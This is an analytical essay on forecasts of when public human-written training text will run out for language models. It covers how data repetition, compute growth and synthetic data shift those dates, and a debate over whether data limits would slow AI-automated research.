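In a summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In the same summary, they put the gain from repetition at 2 to 5 times, which would explain most of the difference between the two totals. Both totals already include repetition, so multiplying either by a number of epochs counts the same benefit twice.

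The second and third steps also depend on each other, because a stricter filter leaves less unique text, which developers then have to repeat more often. Villalobos and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which training on the best tenth of a web corpus gave the best results, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. A filter that strict would leave about 50 trillion unique tokens, compared with about 200 trillion if developers kept 40 percent.

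### The projected dates

For the demand side, the team averaged two projections. One extends the growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4x a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from projected training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, at which C = 0.3 × D², or

D = √(20C/6).

Combined, the two projections imply that training datasets would reach the size of the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens would take 0.3 × (4 × 10^14)² = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOPs, which matches the forecast's figure of about 5 × 10^28.

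Developers often train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models take less compute to run. With five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the forecast date for running out of text moves to 2027 and the compute falls to about 6 × 10^27 FLOPs. With a hundred times the compute-optimal number, the text would have run out in 2025. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had about ten times the compute-optimal ratio.

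The first projection is for the number of tokens in a dataset, while the second is for the number a model sees in training, including repeats. These are equal only while developers train for a single epoch. An effective stock that includes repetition is the right limit for tokens seen, but a dataset without repeats can't exceed the 100 trillion unique tokens. At 2.4x a year, dataset size would reach 100 trillion about a year and a half before it reached 400 trillion.

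### How the dates have fared

The original forecast, that high-quality text would run out by 2024, was wrong. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can work better for training than curated text, which raised the estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says that training sets are approaching this limit, but Qwen3's training set had already exceeded it in 2025, with 36 trillion tokens.

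It is too early to judge the revised date of 2028, but compute has stayed close to the projected path. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. In the forecast, text runs out at a hundred times that compute, which growth of 5x a year would reach in just under three years, again in 2028. Some of the added compute may go to reinforcement learning, which uses little of the stock because the model generates its own training text.

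The 2025 date forecast for running out of text under extreme overtraining has passed, and Qwen3's corpus was only about a tenth of the effective stock. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Such a pause delays the date when the stock runs out but does not increase the stock.

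In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030, but that synthetic data and data other than text would keep training data as a whole from running out. The report estimates that datasets have recently grown 2.7x a year and training compute 4 to 5x. If both rates applied to the same models, tokens per parameter would rise by roughly 50 to 80 percent a year, and text would run out sooner than under compute-optimal training.

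### How many years repetition adds

At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over 100 trillion unique tokens takes 3 × 10^27 FLOPs. If four epochs counted as fresh text, the same stock would support a run on 400 trillion tokens. That run would take 16 times as much compute, because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. If training compute grows 5x a year, four epochs would therefore delay running out of text by only about 1.7 years.

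More epochs add more time, but the effective-data formula limits effective data to U(1 + R*). Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to several sets of runs, and the table uses three of these fits, with R* ranging from 7.75 to 23.82. The extra years are the time it takes for compute to grow from the amount used in a single pass over U to the amount used in a single pass over the stated amount of fresh text.

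| Runs used for the fit | R* | Ceiling on effective data | Extra years at the ceiling | Effective data when the latest epoch is worth half a fresh one | Extra years at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, usual weight decay | 7.75 | 8.8U | 2.7 | 4.9U | 2.0 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 15.0U | 3.4 | 8.0U | 2.6 |
| Muennighoff's C4 runs | 23.82 | 24.8U | 4.0 | 12.9U | 3.2 |

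No finite run reaches the ceiling, so the last two columns are more realistic. They correspond to about 6, 11 and 18 epochs.

The ceilings differ almost threefold, but the dates differ by only 1.3 years because compute is growing so fast. The size of the stock matters more, since its 90% interval covers a factor of 10 in tokens, which is a factor of 100 in compute, or nearly three years of growth. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but that this would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

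### Counting repeats as fresh, or not at all

A forecaster can go wrong in either direction. Suppose that a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens and trains a model with 80 trillion parameters on them for 16 epochs. The run takes 7.7 × 10^29 FLOPs, a budget that the 5x trend would reach in about 2030. The table applies different assumptions about repeated tokens to the corrected Chinchilla law:

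| Assumption | Loss above the floor (nats) | Compute for the same loss with fresh text | Progress beyond a single pass, in years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens count as fresh | 0.0128 | 7.7 × 10^29 | 3.4 |
| R* = 23.82 | 0.0134 | 5.9 × 10^29 | 3.3 |
| R* = 7.75 | 0.0145 | 3.7 × 10^29 | 3.0 |
| R* = 2.9 | 0.0167 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 2.5 |
| Progress stops after one pass | 0.0342 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 0 |

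Forecasts that count repeated tokens as fresh overstate progress by up to about a year, while those that assume scaling ends when the stock runs out understate it by two and a half years or more. The overstatement grows with further repetition, because late epochs still use compute but add almost nothing. At 64 epochs with R* = 7.75, it is about 1.4 years.

Assuming a hard stop also leaves out the option of training a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could equal up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levels off. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the limit is a factor of about 50. The rows with 16 epochs already include part of this gain, since their model is 16 times as large as the best one for a single pass.

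### Why the constants may not hold at the frontier

Lovelace's repeated runs used at most 800 million unique tokens, and 100 trillion is 125,000 times as many. R* varies threefold even among small experiments, and Yan's results suggest that it may also change with corpus size.

The choice of formula matters even more than the constant. Consider four epochs on 100 trillion tokens with 20 trillion parameters. If the repeated tokens were fresh, the loss would be 0.013 nats lower than after a compute-optimal single pass. The effective-data formula with R* = 7.75 reduces that gain by only 0.0005 nats. Lovelace's one-constant penalty, fitted to the same FineWeb runs, is

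P × R × N/U = 0.023 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.014,

which cancels the entire gain. If this penalty held at the frontier, the forecaster who assumed a hard stop would be about right.

The two formulas diverge because the discount on data shrinks with the data term, while the penalty depends only on the number of repetitions and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. A penalty of 0.014 nats hardly matters in a small experiment, where four epochs can lower the loss by more than half a nat, but at the frontier it may equal or exceed the whole remaining improvement.

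Muennighoff's largest four-epoch run, which had the same ratio of parameters to unique tokens, doesn't settle the question, because the measured rise in loss of about 0.01 nats lies between the 0.008 predicted by the effective-data formula and the 0.014 predicted by the penalty. Better training methods could also change the answer. With the coefficient for strong weight decay, the penalty would cancel only a third of the gain, although strong weight decay itself does some harm in a single pass. A forecast for 2030 therefore requires runs on repeated data at several much larger scales, to test whether the harm in nats shrinks as models and corpora grow together.

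### What developers disclose

Developers of open models publish the most about repetition. For example, the Olmo 3 report of December 2025 and the K2-V2 report describe how the developers chose which web text to repeat. Lovelace and colleagues describe three common practices in leading training pipelines: filtering strictly for quality, repeating selected subsets, and adding a late stage of training on specialized text. All three increase how many times a model trains on its best documents, even when most of its corpus appears once.

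There is much less information about the largest commercial models. Villalobos and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their data on dataset growth because neither company had reported a dataset size. They inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each from an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOPs of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. This figure counts every token processed in training, including repeats, so it can't distinguish 13 trillion tokens used once from 3.3 trillion used four times. Training on the smaller corpus would have used only a quarter as much of the stock of text.

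Outsiders can't tell how close these developers are to the limit without knowing the number of unique tokens. They also can't test R* on frontier models, which would require both that number and the loss of a comparable run on fresh text.

### Whether a shortage of data would stop progress

The forecasts have become part of a dispute about how fast AI could improve once it automates AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems take over that research and progress accelerates through better software, with little growth in compute. Forethought accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, but it expects data limits only to slow the acceleration and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

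It makes two arguments about the quantity of data. The first is that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the process doesn't need a growing corpus. The second is that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. This reuse avoids the problems of extra epochs, because each experiment starts with a new model that has not memorized anything.

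The first part is less secure, because the trends that such forecasts extend mostly measure savings in compute. A method can save compute by using more data, as when the Chinchilla results led developers to train smaller models on more text. Once the supply of unique text stops growing, some of these savings may become unavailable and others may shrink. Forethought itself says that much of the measured progress may have come from better data. It also says it is unclear how much language-model training has improved in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent.

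Dwarkesh Patel focused on that doubt in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). Patel sees little clear progress in the sample efficiency of training over the past few years, and attributes most of the recent gains to more and better data. By this account, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

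Larger models wouldn't close that gap. Patel notes that under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. With the corrected coefficients, the reduction is about a factor of 7. Repetition helps somewhat more, but even at the highest ceiling in the table, 24.8U, the two together would cut the data needed by a factor of less than 200. This supports Patel's view that people learn differently from current models. Repetition can still extend scaling by a few years after the stock is used up, even though it would leave models far from human efficiency.

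*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that most such comparisons are unfair, because people bring evolved tendencies and years of sensory experience to each new task. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf take in far less sensory data yet are just as intelligent. A commenter on the reply adds that training for four epochs is useful when data is scarce but irrelevant to comparisons with people. Replaying a memory takes up time that new experience could have filled, so it doesn't add to the total the way extra epochs do.

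Forethought and Patel therefore agree on much of the evidence about current models but differ over what automated researchers could achieve. Forethought expects them to develop a much more efficient learning algorithm, and takes human learning as proof that one is possible. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that lack human sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems.

Repetition also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Forethought gives the example of a research technique that an AI has just invented. Current models understand the Transformer architecture because they trained on millions of explanations and programs that use it in different ways, and a few papers about a new technique would not have the same effect. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes further in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*,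 in the publication Transformer. He argues that much of the skill of AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on experiments that nobody has run, so gathering the data could delay an intelligence explosion by several years.

Synthetic data is the usual answer to both problems, but some of it is a form of reuse. A model that rewrites a document produces new tokens, but the facts in them come from the original text. Counting these tokens as fresh data would repeat the first forecasting error, although varied rewrites may well be more useful for training than exact copies. Models can generate enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

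Synthetic data can add information that repeated text can't when there is an independent way to check it. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times and keep only the solutions that pass a test, which adds information that was not in the training text. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can compound over successive generations of models in areas without such a test, such as creative writing or strategic planning. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human text. Developers who turn to synthetic data will therefore probably keep reusing human text alongside it.
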